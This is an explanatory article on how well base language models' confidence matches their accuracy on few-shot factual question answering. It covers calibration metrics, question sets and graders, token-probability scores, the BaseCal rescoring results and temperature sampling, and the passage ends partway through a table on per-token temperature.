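# Calibration of base language models on few-shot open-domain question answering

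## What does it mean for a base model to be calibrated on factual questions?

A language model is a program that takes the opening of a passage and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that the token comes next. A token is a word or a piece of one. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of text, adjusting it to give more probability to the tokens that actually come next. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Few people use base models directly. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude began as base models and then went through post-training, which uses instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to shape how a model responds.

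Predictions are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often they turn out to be right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. The same test applies to a model that answers questions, as long as each answer can be assigned a confidence, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that the answer is right. Of the answers with confidence 0.7, 70% should be right.

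Calibration matters because a language model writes false answers as fluently as true ones, and a reader who cannot check an answer has little besides the model's confidence to judge it by. Nobody grades a base model's answers during pretraining, or its confidence in them, so it is not obvious why its confidence should match its accuracy. Where the two do match, post-training can weaken the match. Much of the research uses open-domain question answering, in which a model answers factual questions on any subject in free text. In the version discussed here, the model has no documents to consult and must rely on what it learned in training.

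### How a text predictor comes to answer questions

A base model produces text one token at a time. It computes the probabilities for the next token, a selection rule picks one, the program appends that token to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is therefore a product with one factor per token:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

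Nothing in this procedure makes the model answer a question. After the bare line "What is the capital of Australia?" a perfectly good continuation is another quiz question, since the web is full of lists of quiz questions. Four lettered options would also do, or the rest of a blog post about a trip to Canberra. The usual remedy is a few-shot prompt, which places several solved examples before the question:

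```
Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
Answer: Mercury
Question: Who painted Guernica?
Answer: Pablo Picasso
Question: What is the capital of Australia?
Answer:
```

The most likely continuation is now the name of a city followed by a line break, where the evaluation program cuts off the text. The examples set the form of the answer but contain no facts about Australia.

There is no standard number of examples. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, put ten before each trivia question when they sampled answers from Anthropic's own base models, which had up to 52 billion parameters. They did so only to get answers in a format their automatic grader could read. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) at Apple used five to test more than two dozen base models in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Cole, Zhang and colleagues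 (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, used four with Google's PaLM model and drew new ones for every question, which keeps one lucky or unlucky choice of examples from skewing the whole result.

### Measuring the match

An evaluator needs two things for each question, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out: a confidence score and a verdict on whether the answer is correct. A model is then perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if, for every value *p* that its confidence takes,

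P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

Calibration is a property of a set of answers and doesn't determine whether any single answer is correct. The same model can be calibrated on one set of questions but not on another.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and its confidence takes only three values.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 41 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
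| 0.6 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each group against its confidence. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Here the model is overconfident at 0.9, where the point lies below the diagonal, and underconfident at 0.3, where the point lies above it.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

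ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of answers in group *m* and N the number of all answers. In the example this gives 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06.

Real confidences take many values, so the evaluator sorts the answers into bins, and the result depends on the bins chosen. If all 100 answers in the example go into a single bin, the average confidence is 0.69, the accuracy is 0.67, and the ECE is only 0.02, because overconfidence in the high-confidence answers cancels underconfidence in the low-confidence ones. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, as do Cole and colleagues. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width, some of which may hold very few answers. Nakkiran and colleagues smooth the curve instead of using hard bins.

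Chance also inflates ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers, all with confidence 0.7, the share that is correct will typically miss 0.7 by three or four percentage points. ECE adds up absolute gaps, so these misses do not cancel across bins. With a thousand questions in ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.03. With ten thousand questions, the most that Nakkiran and colleagues took from any one dataset, it would be about 0.01. A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between two papers' ECE figures therefore means very little.

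A model can also have a low ECE even if its confidence scores don't help show which answers to trust. The model in the example got 67 of its 100 answers right. If a second model gave the same 100 answers, each with a confidence of 0.67, they would all fall into one bin where confidence equals accuracy, and the ECE would be exactly 0.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) detects this failure. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. For the constant model every comparison is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. The first model has 67 × 33 = 2,211 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,200 of them and ties in 681, which gives an AUROC of 0.70. However, AUROC misses miscalibration that ECE would detect. Halving every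 confidence leaves the AUROC at 0.70, even though the confidences can no longer be read as probabilities.

The Brier score penalizes both faults. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. A model that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.25. The three-valued model scores 0.199, better than the constant model's 0.221, even though it is less calibrated. In a standard decomposition of the score, both models start from 0.221, which depends only on how often the answers are right overall. Separating better answers from worse ones lowers the three-valued model's score by 0.027, while miscalibration raises it by only 0.005. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities.

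Someone who wants to use the answers may care most about selective answering, in which the system answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Cole and colleagues report coverage at 80% accuracy, or C@80, which is the largest share of questions the system can answer, starting with those it is most confident about, while getting at least 80% of them right. With a threshold just below 0.9, the three-valued model answers 50 questions and gets 82% of them right. If the threshold is lowered to include the group at 0.6, the model answers 80 questions and gets 59 right, or 74%, which is too low, so its C@80 is 50. The constant model can only answer everything or nothing, and its C@80 is 0.

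| Measure | Three-valued model | Constant model |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.06 | 0 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.199 | 0.221 |
| C@80 (higher is better) | 50 | 0 |

C@80 can be misleading when question sets differ in difficulty, because a model that gets 80% of all questions right has a C@80 of 100 even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

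### The questions and who marks the answers

All of these measures take as given whether each answer is correct. In practice, that judgment depends on the question set and the grader, and both can change the result.

Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) gathered the roughly 95,000 questions and answers in *TriviaQA* from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. They meant the set to test reading and supplied documents with each question, but researchers leave the documents out when they want to test a model's memory. Quiz enthusiasts wrote the questions, such as "What is solid CO2 commonly called?" (dry ice). In a sample of 200, about 93% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. This makes grading easier because Wikipedia records alternative names for its subjects, and the grader can accept any of them.

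Natural Questions is messier because its questions are real Google searches, which people don't write for an examiner. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, in *Natural Questions*, showed each query to an annotator with a Wikipedia page and asked for a short answer if the page contained one. For "what color was john wilkes booth's hair", the annotator marked "jet-black". The public release has more than 300,000 training questions, and a version called NQ-Open drops the page so that the question stands alone. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that a question often has several acceptable answers and that it is often unclear whether a given answer is acceptable. Annotators in a later project, which Cole and colleagues cite, judged more than half of the NQ-Open questions underspecified.

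In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) judged that both sets had become too easy for the leading models. Their replacement, OpenAI's SimpleQA, has 4,326 questions with a single indisputable answer, such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). The question writers looked at four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept a question only if at least one of the four was wrong. GPT-4o got 38% of the final set right. SimpleQA is hard for any model, but selecting questions this way also skews it as a test of calibration for GPT-4 and its relatives. If a model's confidence is accurate on questions in general, its accuracy at each level of confidence will be lower on questions chosen because it tends to fail them, so it will look overconfident.

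The simplest grader is a program that puts the answer into lower case, strips the punctuation and checks whether the result equals one of the accepted answers. Its mistakes are mostly rejections of correct answers. When Joshi and colleagues went through 100 answers that string matching had rejected, they found three that were valid but missing from the key, three where the key itself was wrong, and twelve that were partly right, such as "Napoleonic" for "Napoleonic Wars". The problem grew with newer models. According to *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), string matching severely underestimates accuracy on NQ-Open, mainly because it rejects right answers that are worded differently. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) puts GPT-4 at 62% on Natural Questions by string matching and at about 80% by human judgement, and the two methods also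 rank the models differently. The underestimate is probably smaller, though not zero, for a base model with a few-shot prompt, because it gives shorter answers than GPT-4, a chat assistant that tends to answer in sentences.

In the worked example, the grader accepted 41 of the 50 answers with confidence 0.9. If 45 were in fact right, and the grader rejected four of them over differences such as "JFK" where the key had only "John F. Kennedy", then the model was perfectly calibrated in this group and the grader caused 0.04 of its total ECE of 0.06. If a grader rejects one right answer in ten at every confidence level, a perfectly calibrated model gets an ECE equal to a tenth of its true accuracy, and all of that error looks like overconfidence.

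More recent studies therefore often use a second language model as the judge. It is given the question, the accepted answer and the model's answer, and classifies whether the two answers match. Wei and colleagues read 300 of their judge's verdicts and disagreed with two. They also estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty. This limits measured accuracy, so answers with a well-founded confidence of 0.99 may be marked correct only about 96% of the time.

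*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) reports that judging models agree with human graders better than word-overlap measures do, and that their verdicts depend less on answer length. Some confidence scores fall as answers get longer, so if the grader also wrongly rejects long answers, the score will appear to predict errors when both are only responding to length. The choice of grader can even change which method of estimating confidence ranks first. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) demonstrates this by choosing, for each method in turn, the grader that gives it the best result. For its own standard, it averages over several judging models. A small lead under a single grader is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

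### One token or many

Multiple choice removes most of these difficulties. The prompt labels the options (A), (B), (C) and so on, and the model answers with a letter, which is a single token. The probabilities the model assigns to the letters are its confidences in the options, with no further processing, and the grader only has to compare the model's letter with the correct one.

Early tests found base models well calibrated in this format. Kadavath and colleagues tested models from 800 million to 52 billion parameters on BIG-Bench, a large collaborative collection of tasks, and on several other sets, including the exam questions of MMLU and the logic puzzles of LogiQA. The largest models came close to the diagonal of the reliability diagram, even on LogiQA, which was hard for them. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and it improved further when the prompt contained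 five solved examples instead of none. Accuracy and calibration were not noticeably correlated across the BIG-Bench tasks, so the good calibration was not just a result of easy questions.

However, the result depended on the format. Calibration got worse when the options had no letters and the model had to write out its choice in full. It also got worse, and accuracy fell sharply, when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even the 52-billion-parameter model chose too rarely. Their explanation is that ordinary multiple choice only requires the model to weigh a few concrete options against each other, one of which is sure to be right. Judging whether an answer is right on its own merits is harder. An open question resembles this harder task because the right answer may not be among the candidates the model would produce.

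Free-text answers also make confidence harder to measure, because a model can spread its probability for one answer over several strings. In an example from Nakkiran and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose it gives these three strings probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15. Its total probability for Paris is then 0.95, but an evaluator who uses only the likeliest string will record a confidence of 0.50 and conclude that the model is badly underconfident. The first token's probability is no more reliable, since "The" can begin a right answer or a wrong one.

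Base models' token probabilities are typically calibrated, but this does not by itself make confidence in whole answers calibrated. For a free-text answer, the evaluator has to construct a confidence score from the probability of the text, the agreement among repeated samples, or the model's own judgement of a proposed answer.

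## Does the probability of the answer text show how likely the answer is to be right?

The confidence score that takes the least computation is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. The evaluator usually has the model generate the answer greedily, picking the most probable token at every step, and multiplies the probabilities of those tokens. The model has already computed these probabilities by the time it finishes the answer, so the score requires no further samples and no second question.

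The product of the token probabilities is the probability that the model, sampling at random, writes exactly this string. Even if the model spread its probability perfectly over the possible answers, this number could differ from the chance that the answer is right, because it also depends on the answer's wording and length.

The scored text also needs to mark where the answer ends. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026), which documents software that tests models on addition, illustrates this with the numbers 2 and 20. If an evaluator scores only the token "2", the result includes the probability of 20 and of every other number that begins with 2. Scoring the line break after the answer as one more token fixes this. The same problem arises with "Paris", because "Paris, France" begins with it.

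### One answer in several wordings

Suppose a model puts all its probability for the capital of France on four complete strings.

| String | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.5 |
| "It's Paris" | 0.2 |
| "Paris, France" | 0.1 |
| "Lyon" | 0.2 |

The likeliest string has a probability of 0.5, but three of the strings give the answer Paris, and together they have 0.8. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, write this sum as

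p(c | x) = Σ_{s ∈ c} p(s | x)

where x is the prompt and c is the set of all strings s that share a meaning.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this splitting of probability in *Surface Form Competition*. The probabilities of all possible strings sum to 1, so any probability that goes to "PC" is unavailable to "computer". This can even push the right answer out of first place. If the model had spread its 0.8 for Paris evenly over five wordings, each would have 0.16, and "Lyon" would be the most likely string. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that in multiple choice, strings outside the listed options cannot change the model's choice as long as their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options. A few-shot prompt with short answers should also help, since it leaves little probability for full sentences.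 The confidence score still leaves out any probability that goes to other wordings, because the evaluator scores only one string.

Adding up the probabilities of every wording of an answer would solve the problem, but nobody can list them all. Kuhn and colleagues call the full sum intractable for free text, so they judge confidence scores by AUROC instead of the Brier score. A partial sum over the wordings found in repeated samples is feasible, but drawing the samples takes extra compute.

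### Longer answers get lower scores

Each further token multiplies the product by a number that is at most one. Two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 give 0.54. An answer of ten tokens with 0.9 at every step gets 0.35, while a one-token answer keeps its 0.9. The usual correction, length normalisation, replaces the product with an average. Some researchers take the arithmetic mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.75 for the two-token answer. Others take the geometric mean, which for an answer of T tokens is the T-th root of the product:

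p̄(y | x) = p(y | x)^(1/T)

For the same answer this gives 0.73.

The penalty for length is sometimes correct. If the right first name has a probability of 0.9 and the right surname after it has a probability of 0.6, the correct confidence is 0.54, because the answer is right only if both names are. But if the surname's probability is 0.6 only because it can be spelled two ways, the penalty makes the confidence too low. The product and the average of the probabilities are the same in both cases, so neither shows which case applies.

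The first evidence for length normalisation came from machine translation and speech recognition. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, found that it improved the detection of errors and unfamiliar inputs with one exception, where long outputs probably did contain more mistakes, so dividing by length hid a useful signal. Kuhn and colleagues expect something similar for TriviaQA, because its accepted answers are short and a long answer may well deserve less confidence. They tested normalisation on OPT base models with up to 30 billion parameters. It had no effect on TriviaQA but a large effect on CoQA, where the questions are about a supporting passage and the answers vary more in length.

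*MARS* (2024), which proposes a different way of weighting tokens, points out that length-normalised scores do not form a probability distribution. An average of token probabilities isn't the probability of anything, so there is no particular reason for it to match the share of right answers.

Suppose a model does not know who won an award and spreads its guesses over several names. The first token of its guess has a probability of 0.2. Three more tokens complete the name, and each has a probability of 0.95 because the first token has nearly settled them. The product of the four probabilities is 0.17, the geometric mean is 0.64 and the arithmetic mean is 0.76. If the model is right in about one such case in five, the product is close to its actual accuracy and both averages are much too high. The averages normalise for the length of the answer. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty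 Estimation Methods* calls normalisation an ad hoc solution, but it remains common practice, and *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) gives that as its reason for using it.

### Separating right answers from wrong ones

A score can help rank answers by how likely they are to be right even if it is not an accurate probability. Kadavath and colleagues tested this on their base models by averaging the loss, the negative logarithm of each token's probability, over the greedy answer. This ranks answers the same way as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. On TriviaQA, right answers tended to have lower loss than wrong ones. The researchers used the average rather than the sum so that answer length would not affect the score, because harder problems often need longer answers, especially in HumanEval,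 a set of programming tasks.

In a second test, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each question and estimated the entropy of the model's answers by averaging −log p(y | x) over the samples. Entropy is low when the model keeps producing the same string and high when its probability is spread over many strings. They reasoned that a model that can answer correctly would repeat its answer, while one that cannot would give a different answer each time. On TriviaQA, entropy was lower on average for questions the model got right. On HumanEval, however, entropy predicted correctness less well as the models grew, because larger models wrote many different programs that all worked. They concluded that entropy is not a robust measure of whether a model can answer a question correctly.

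That objection has less force for trivia questions, most of which have one short answer, but different wordings cause the same problem on a smaller scale. In the example with Paris and Lyon, the entropy over the four strings is 1.22 (with natural logarithms), while the entropy over the two answers is only 0.50. Kuhn and colleagues found that entropy over meanings predicted the errors of the 30-billion-parameter OPT model on TriviaQA with an AUROC of 0.83, better than entropy over strings. These entropies can exceed 1, so they are not confidences, and Kadavath and colleagues present both of their tests as ways to tell right answers from wrong ones without achieving calibration.

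More recent work suggests that the plain product is a better ranking score than its reputation. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, derive it from a scoring rule that charges a forecaster nothing if the outcome is the string with the highest probability and one point otherwise. If the outcomes follow the model's own probabilities, the expected charge is

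1 − max_y p(y | x)

so the natural measure of uncertainty is the probability missing from the likeliest string. Finding that string would mean searching an astronomical number of candidates, and Aichberger and colleagues use the greedy answer as a stand-in. They compared its unnormalised probability with five entropy measures that each needed ten samples. The questions came from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SVAMP, a set of elementary arithmetic problems.

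For the base versions of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Falcon Mamba (7 billion), the greedy probability reached an average AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84 on short answers graded by word overlap. The best entropy measure for each model reached 0.80 to 0.83. When a language model graded the answers instead, the greedy probability fell to about 0.73 and its lead over the best entropy measure shrank to 0.01 or less, so the choice of grader mattered far more than the choice of score. When the models answered in full sentences, the greedy probability reached only 0.61 to 0.65, as one would expect if much of it then reflects phrasing. AUROC measures only how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, so these results don't show whether an answer with a probability of 0.7 is right 70% of the time.

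### Early tests of calibration

The first broad test came out badly. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, examined T5, BART and GPT-2 and found them poorly calibrated and often overconfident, with most confidences close to 0 or 1. They used multiple-choice questions and questions with an answer to be found in a passage. They left out free-text answers because they had no reliable way to grade paraphrases. Their confidence was the probability of one candidate divided by the total for all candidates:

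P_N(y | x) = p(y | x) / Σ_{y′} p(y′ | x)

On the held-out multiple-choice test sets, T5 with 3 billion parameters got 31% right and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.23. GPT-2 with 0.7 billion parameters got 27% right, close to guessing, with an ECE of 0.24. BART was similar. UnifiedQA, a version of T5 fine-tuned to answer questions, got 77% right with an ECE of 0.095, but its ECE rose to 0.22 on harder exam questions.

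Jiang and colleagues then tried several remedies on UnifiedQA. Further fine-tuning that pushed the right candidate's score above the others lowered the ECE from 0.095 to 0.057. Temperature scaling, which divides all the log probabilities by one constant fitted on questions with known answers, brought the ECE down to 0.049. On the exam questions, it nearly halved the remaining error, from 0.144 to 0.075. Another remedy addressed wording, which could greatly affect the probability. In one example, replacing "devoted" with "dedicated" raised it from 0.04 to 0.94. Jiang and colleagues used a translation system to turn each candidate into German and back, then summed the probabilities of the resulting paraphrases. This lowered the ECE from 0.057 to 0.051. None of the remedies helped much with answers taken from a passage.

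We can infer little about today's base models from this history. Of the three models, only GPT-2 was trained purely to predict the next token, and it was too small to do the task. T5 and BART were trained to restore missing or damaged text. However, Jiang and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.067 for the 11-billion-parameter UnifiedQA. Kadavath and colleagues later found the same trend in much larger base models.

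### BaseCal: rescoring another model's answers

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, studied this question for free-text answers using Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Olmo 2, whose developers have released both base and post-trained models. The prompt asked for a brief answer and gave five solved examples, with no supporting passage. They measured confidence as the arithmetic mean of the token probabilities.

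On TriviaQA, the reliability diagrams of the base models lay closer to the diagonal than those of their post-trained versions in all three families. Olmo 2 also had checkpoints from intermediate stages of post-training, and its ECE rose from 0.16 after instruction tuning to 0.20 after preference training and 0.21 after reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues give only diagrams for the base models, not ECE figures, and do not say whose answers the base models were scoring in them.

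In their main experiment, the post-trained model wrote an answer, and the base model then computed the probability it would have given to each token of that answer after the same prompt. The mean of these probabilities became the new confidence. The answer stayed the same, so any change in ECE came from the new score. The table gives the ECE for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models.

| Post-trained model | Scored by | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | SQuAD |
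|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | itself | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | its base model | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | itself | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | its base model | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Olmo 2 7B | itself | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Olmo 2 7B | its base model | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

Rescoring lowered the calibration error in every case, usually by about half and on TriviaQA by two thirds or more. Larger models had lower error after rescoring. Among the Qwen2.5 models on TriviaQA, the ECE fell from 0.11 at 7 billion parameters to 0.04 at 72 billion.

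Running a second model takes time and memory, so Tan and colleagues also built a shortcut. A model computes its token probabilities from a long list of numbers called the final hidden state. They trained a linear map from the post-trained model's final state to the base model's, using at most 10,000 questions per set and no answer key. The base model's output layer then turned the mapped state into probabilities. Averaged over all question sets and models, the ECE was 0.19, against 0.16 for full rescoring. The linear map could recover most of the information behind the better scores, so post-training had not erased it.

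### Why the error differs between question sets

The Llama base model looks well calibrated on TriviaQA, but on SQuAD its scores differ from the observed accuracy by 30 percentage points on average. A reader would need to know what kind of question a score of 0.8 belongs to before treating it as a probability. The base model is better calibrated than the post-trained one on every dataset, but "base models are calibrated" is still too broad a claim for this score.

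Part of the spread probably comes from averaging over tokens. When a model cannot answer a question, its guess still contains many tokens that are easy to predict from the ones before, as in the award example, so the mean stays high on harder sets while accuracy falls. On an easier set, accuracy is high enough to match the mean. Results on MMLU fit this explanation. Each answer there is a single letter, so the mean is that letter's probability, and the ECE after rescoring was only 0.04 or 0.05 in all three families. However, multiple choice also guarantees that the right answer is on the list, so the low ECE may not be due only to the lack of averaging.

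*Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (Si, Gan and colleagues, 2022) found a similar spread with the geometric mean. It tested code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 line, with few-shot prompts and no documents.

| Question set | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 74% | 0.04 |
| Natural Questions | 41% | 0.19 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 30% | 0.25 |

Most of the error was overconfidence, which grew as accuracy fell. Answers were graded by exact string matching, which rejects correct paraphrases, and this accounts for some of the overconfidence. Rejected paraphrases can explain little of it in BaseCal, where a language model graded the answers and disagreed with a human on one answer in a hundred.

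Questions also differ in how many reasonable answers they have. Annotators wrote SQuAD's questions about a Wikipedia passage that the reader was supposed to have at hand. Jiang and colleagues quote one such question: "What type of person can not be attributed civil disobedience?" Without the passage, several answers are reasonable, but the answer key may accept only one. A model could in principle allow for this by spreading its probability over more answers, but averaging over tokens would hide much of that spread.

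In BaseCal, the base model scored answers written by its post-trained version, which may affect how well calibrated it looks. A model picks its greedy answer for its high probability, and picking the highest of several imperfect estimates favours those that are too high. Answers from another model avoid some of this bias, so the base model may look better calibrated than it would on its own answers. It may also look worse, because the post-trained model may use wording to which the base model assigns a low probability, which lowers the score of a right answer. The size of either effect is unknown. Si and colleagues scored code-davinci-002's own answers and still found large differences between question sets, so scoring another model's answers is unlikely to be the main cause of such differences. But OpenAI has not published the full training recipe for code-davinci-002, so these results are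 weaker evidence about base models than results from Llama or Olmo would be.

A few thousand graded answers are enough to correct much of the error. Temperature scaling brought the post-trained Llama model to an ECE of 0.05 on Natural Questions and 0.09 on SQuAD, far lower than rescoring did. But when Tan and colleagues fitted the correction on one question set and applied it to another, the ECE was on average 0.09 higher than with a correction fitted on the second set. The map between hidden states, which is fitted without graded answers, showed no such increase on average.

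Even without correction, the scores help in deciding which answers to trust first. When Si and colleagues tested on Natural Questions, 83% of the most confident tenth of answers were right, about twice the overall rate. It is less clear whether the plain product of token probabilities would be better calibrated. Aichberger and colleagues applied it to base models' own answers but measured only how well it ranked them, while BaseCal measured calibration but used an average. Cole and colleagues found that agreement among repeated samples from PaLM was a more reliable guide than likelihood.

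## How does sampling at different temperatures produce a set of candidate answers?

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so it produces one answer with one probability and leaves out the other answers the model could have given. To find them, an evaluator runs the same few-shot prompt many times and draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The distinct answers form a candidate set, and the share of runs that gave an answer is its agreement score. Both the set and the scores depend on how the evaluator cleans up the samples and on the temperature, which controls how random the draws are.

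### From raw text to distinct answers

After answering, a base model usually goes on to write another question in the same format, so the evaluator has to cut off the extra text. Kuhn and colleagues cut at the first "Q:" or "Question:". In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) cut at the first line break, comma or full stop, then normalised capitals, articles, punctuation and spaces, much as a string-matching grader does. Cutting at the comma helps when it turns "Paris, France" into "Paris", but the same rule would spoil correct answers by turning "John F. Kennedy" into "John F" and "1,500" into "1".

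Suppose the question is which American president bought Louisiana from France, and ten samples look like this after cleaning:

| Answer text | Samples |
|---|---|
| thomas jefferson | 4 |
| jefferson | 2 |
| president jefferson | 1 |
| james monroe | 2 |
| james madison | 1 |

Merging only identical strings leaves five candidates, and the leading one has an agreement score of 0.4. Grouping the strings by meaning leaves three, and the answer "Jefferson" has a score of 0.7.

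Kuhn and colleagues group answers by meaning, putting two answers in the same group only if each implies the other. "Paris" alone implies nothing, so they put the question in front of each answer. A small classifier called DeBERTa then tests for entailment in both directions. One direction would not be enough, because "Edinburgh" implies "a city in Scotland" but not the reverse. When they labelled 300 TriviaQA samples by hand, the classifier's results matched their labels on 92.7%.

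To save time, the program compares each new answer only with the first member of each existing group. The classifier sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent, so the groups can depend on the order of the answers. Kuhn and colleagues noticed no problem from this in practice.

Numbers and dates cause more trouble. According to *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, such classifiers often fail to match "20" with "twenty", and they sometimes match two dates a day apart. To prevent this, the paper converts all numbers to digits and all dates to one format before grouping.

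A general-purpose language model can also judge whether two answers agree. The same paper used one, Claude 4.5, to audit the classifier's groups for 100 questions from Natural Questions, and a person reviewed its verdicts. The classifier had grouped the answers correctly for 94% of the questions. Most errors were refusals worded differently, such as "I am not sure, but...", which the classifier had put into separate groups. An instruction-tuned model wrote these refusals, and a base model prompted with solved examples should seldom produce them.

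### What temperature changes

For every token *v* in its vocabulary, a language model computes a raw score z_v, called a logit. The sampling program turns these scores into probabilities after dividing them by the temperature T, as Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, set out:

p_T(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

This is the same as raising each of the model's own probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them so that they add up to 1:

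p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σ_u p(u)^(1/T)

At T = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. A lower temperature moves probability towards the most likely tokens, and as T approaches 0 sampling becomes greedy decoding. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal.

Take a question with four possible answers of one token each, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10.

| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
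|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of answer A | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Probability of answer B | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Probability of answer C | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Probability of answer D | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Chance that ten samples include D | 25% | 65% | 84% |
| Average number of distinct answers in ten samples | 2.6 | 3.4 | 3.7 |

The chance that *n* independent samples include an answer of probability *q* is 1 − (1 − q)^n. To have a 95% chance of finding D, the evaluator needs 102 samples at T = 0.5, 29 at T = 1 and 17 at T = 2. A higher temperature therefore saves a lot of computation if D is the right answer, but it doesn't help if A is right, since ten samples almost always include A at any of the three temperatures.

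The example leaves out the rest of the vocabulary, and those other tokens limit how high the temperature can be set. Suppose the model spreads a total probability of 0.001 evenly over 10,000 other tokens, none of which begins a sensible answer. At T = 1 these tokens come up once in a thousand samples. At T = 2 they come up in more than 60% of samples, because taking the square root raises a tiny probability by a far larger factor than a large one.

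One badly chosen token makes further bad tokens more likely. Du and colleagues measured the average entropy of the next-token probabilities as they raised the temperature, and it climbed slowly at first and then jumped. When they repeated the measurement with the text fixed at the greedy output, so that temperature affected only the calculation of the probabilities, the entropy stayed low. The jump therefore came mostly from the text the model had already written. Mistakes have less room to build up in a short trivia answer, but a bad first token is enough to ruin it.

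Many sampling programs reduce this problem by excluding unlikely tokens. Quach and colleagues sampled at T = 1 from only the 50 most probable tokens at each step. This removes most of the nonsense, but an answer that begins with a token outside those 50 can never enter the candidate set.

### Tempering each token and tempering the whole answer

Most answers have more than one token, and the program applies the temperature at every step separately. The probability of sampling a whole answer *y* is then

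p_T(y | x) = Π_t [ p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})^(1/T) / Z_t ]

where Z_t is the sum of p(v | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})^(1/T) over all tokens *v*. This sum depends on the tokens already written, so it differs from one answer to another. If the temperature acted on whole answers, a single sum would serve for all of them.

The difference can reverse the effect of temperature. Suppose the model, for the Louisiana question, gives Thomas Jefferson a probability of 0.40 and James Madison, James Monroe and James Polk 0.20 each. The first token is then "James" with probability 0.6 and "Thomas" with probability 0.4, and after "Thomas" the surname is certain.

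| | Thomas Jefferson | Each of the three Jameses |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| T = 0.5, applied to each token | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| T = 0.5, applied to whole answers | 0.57 | 0.14 |
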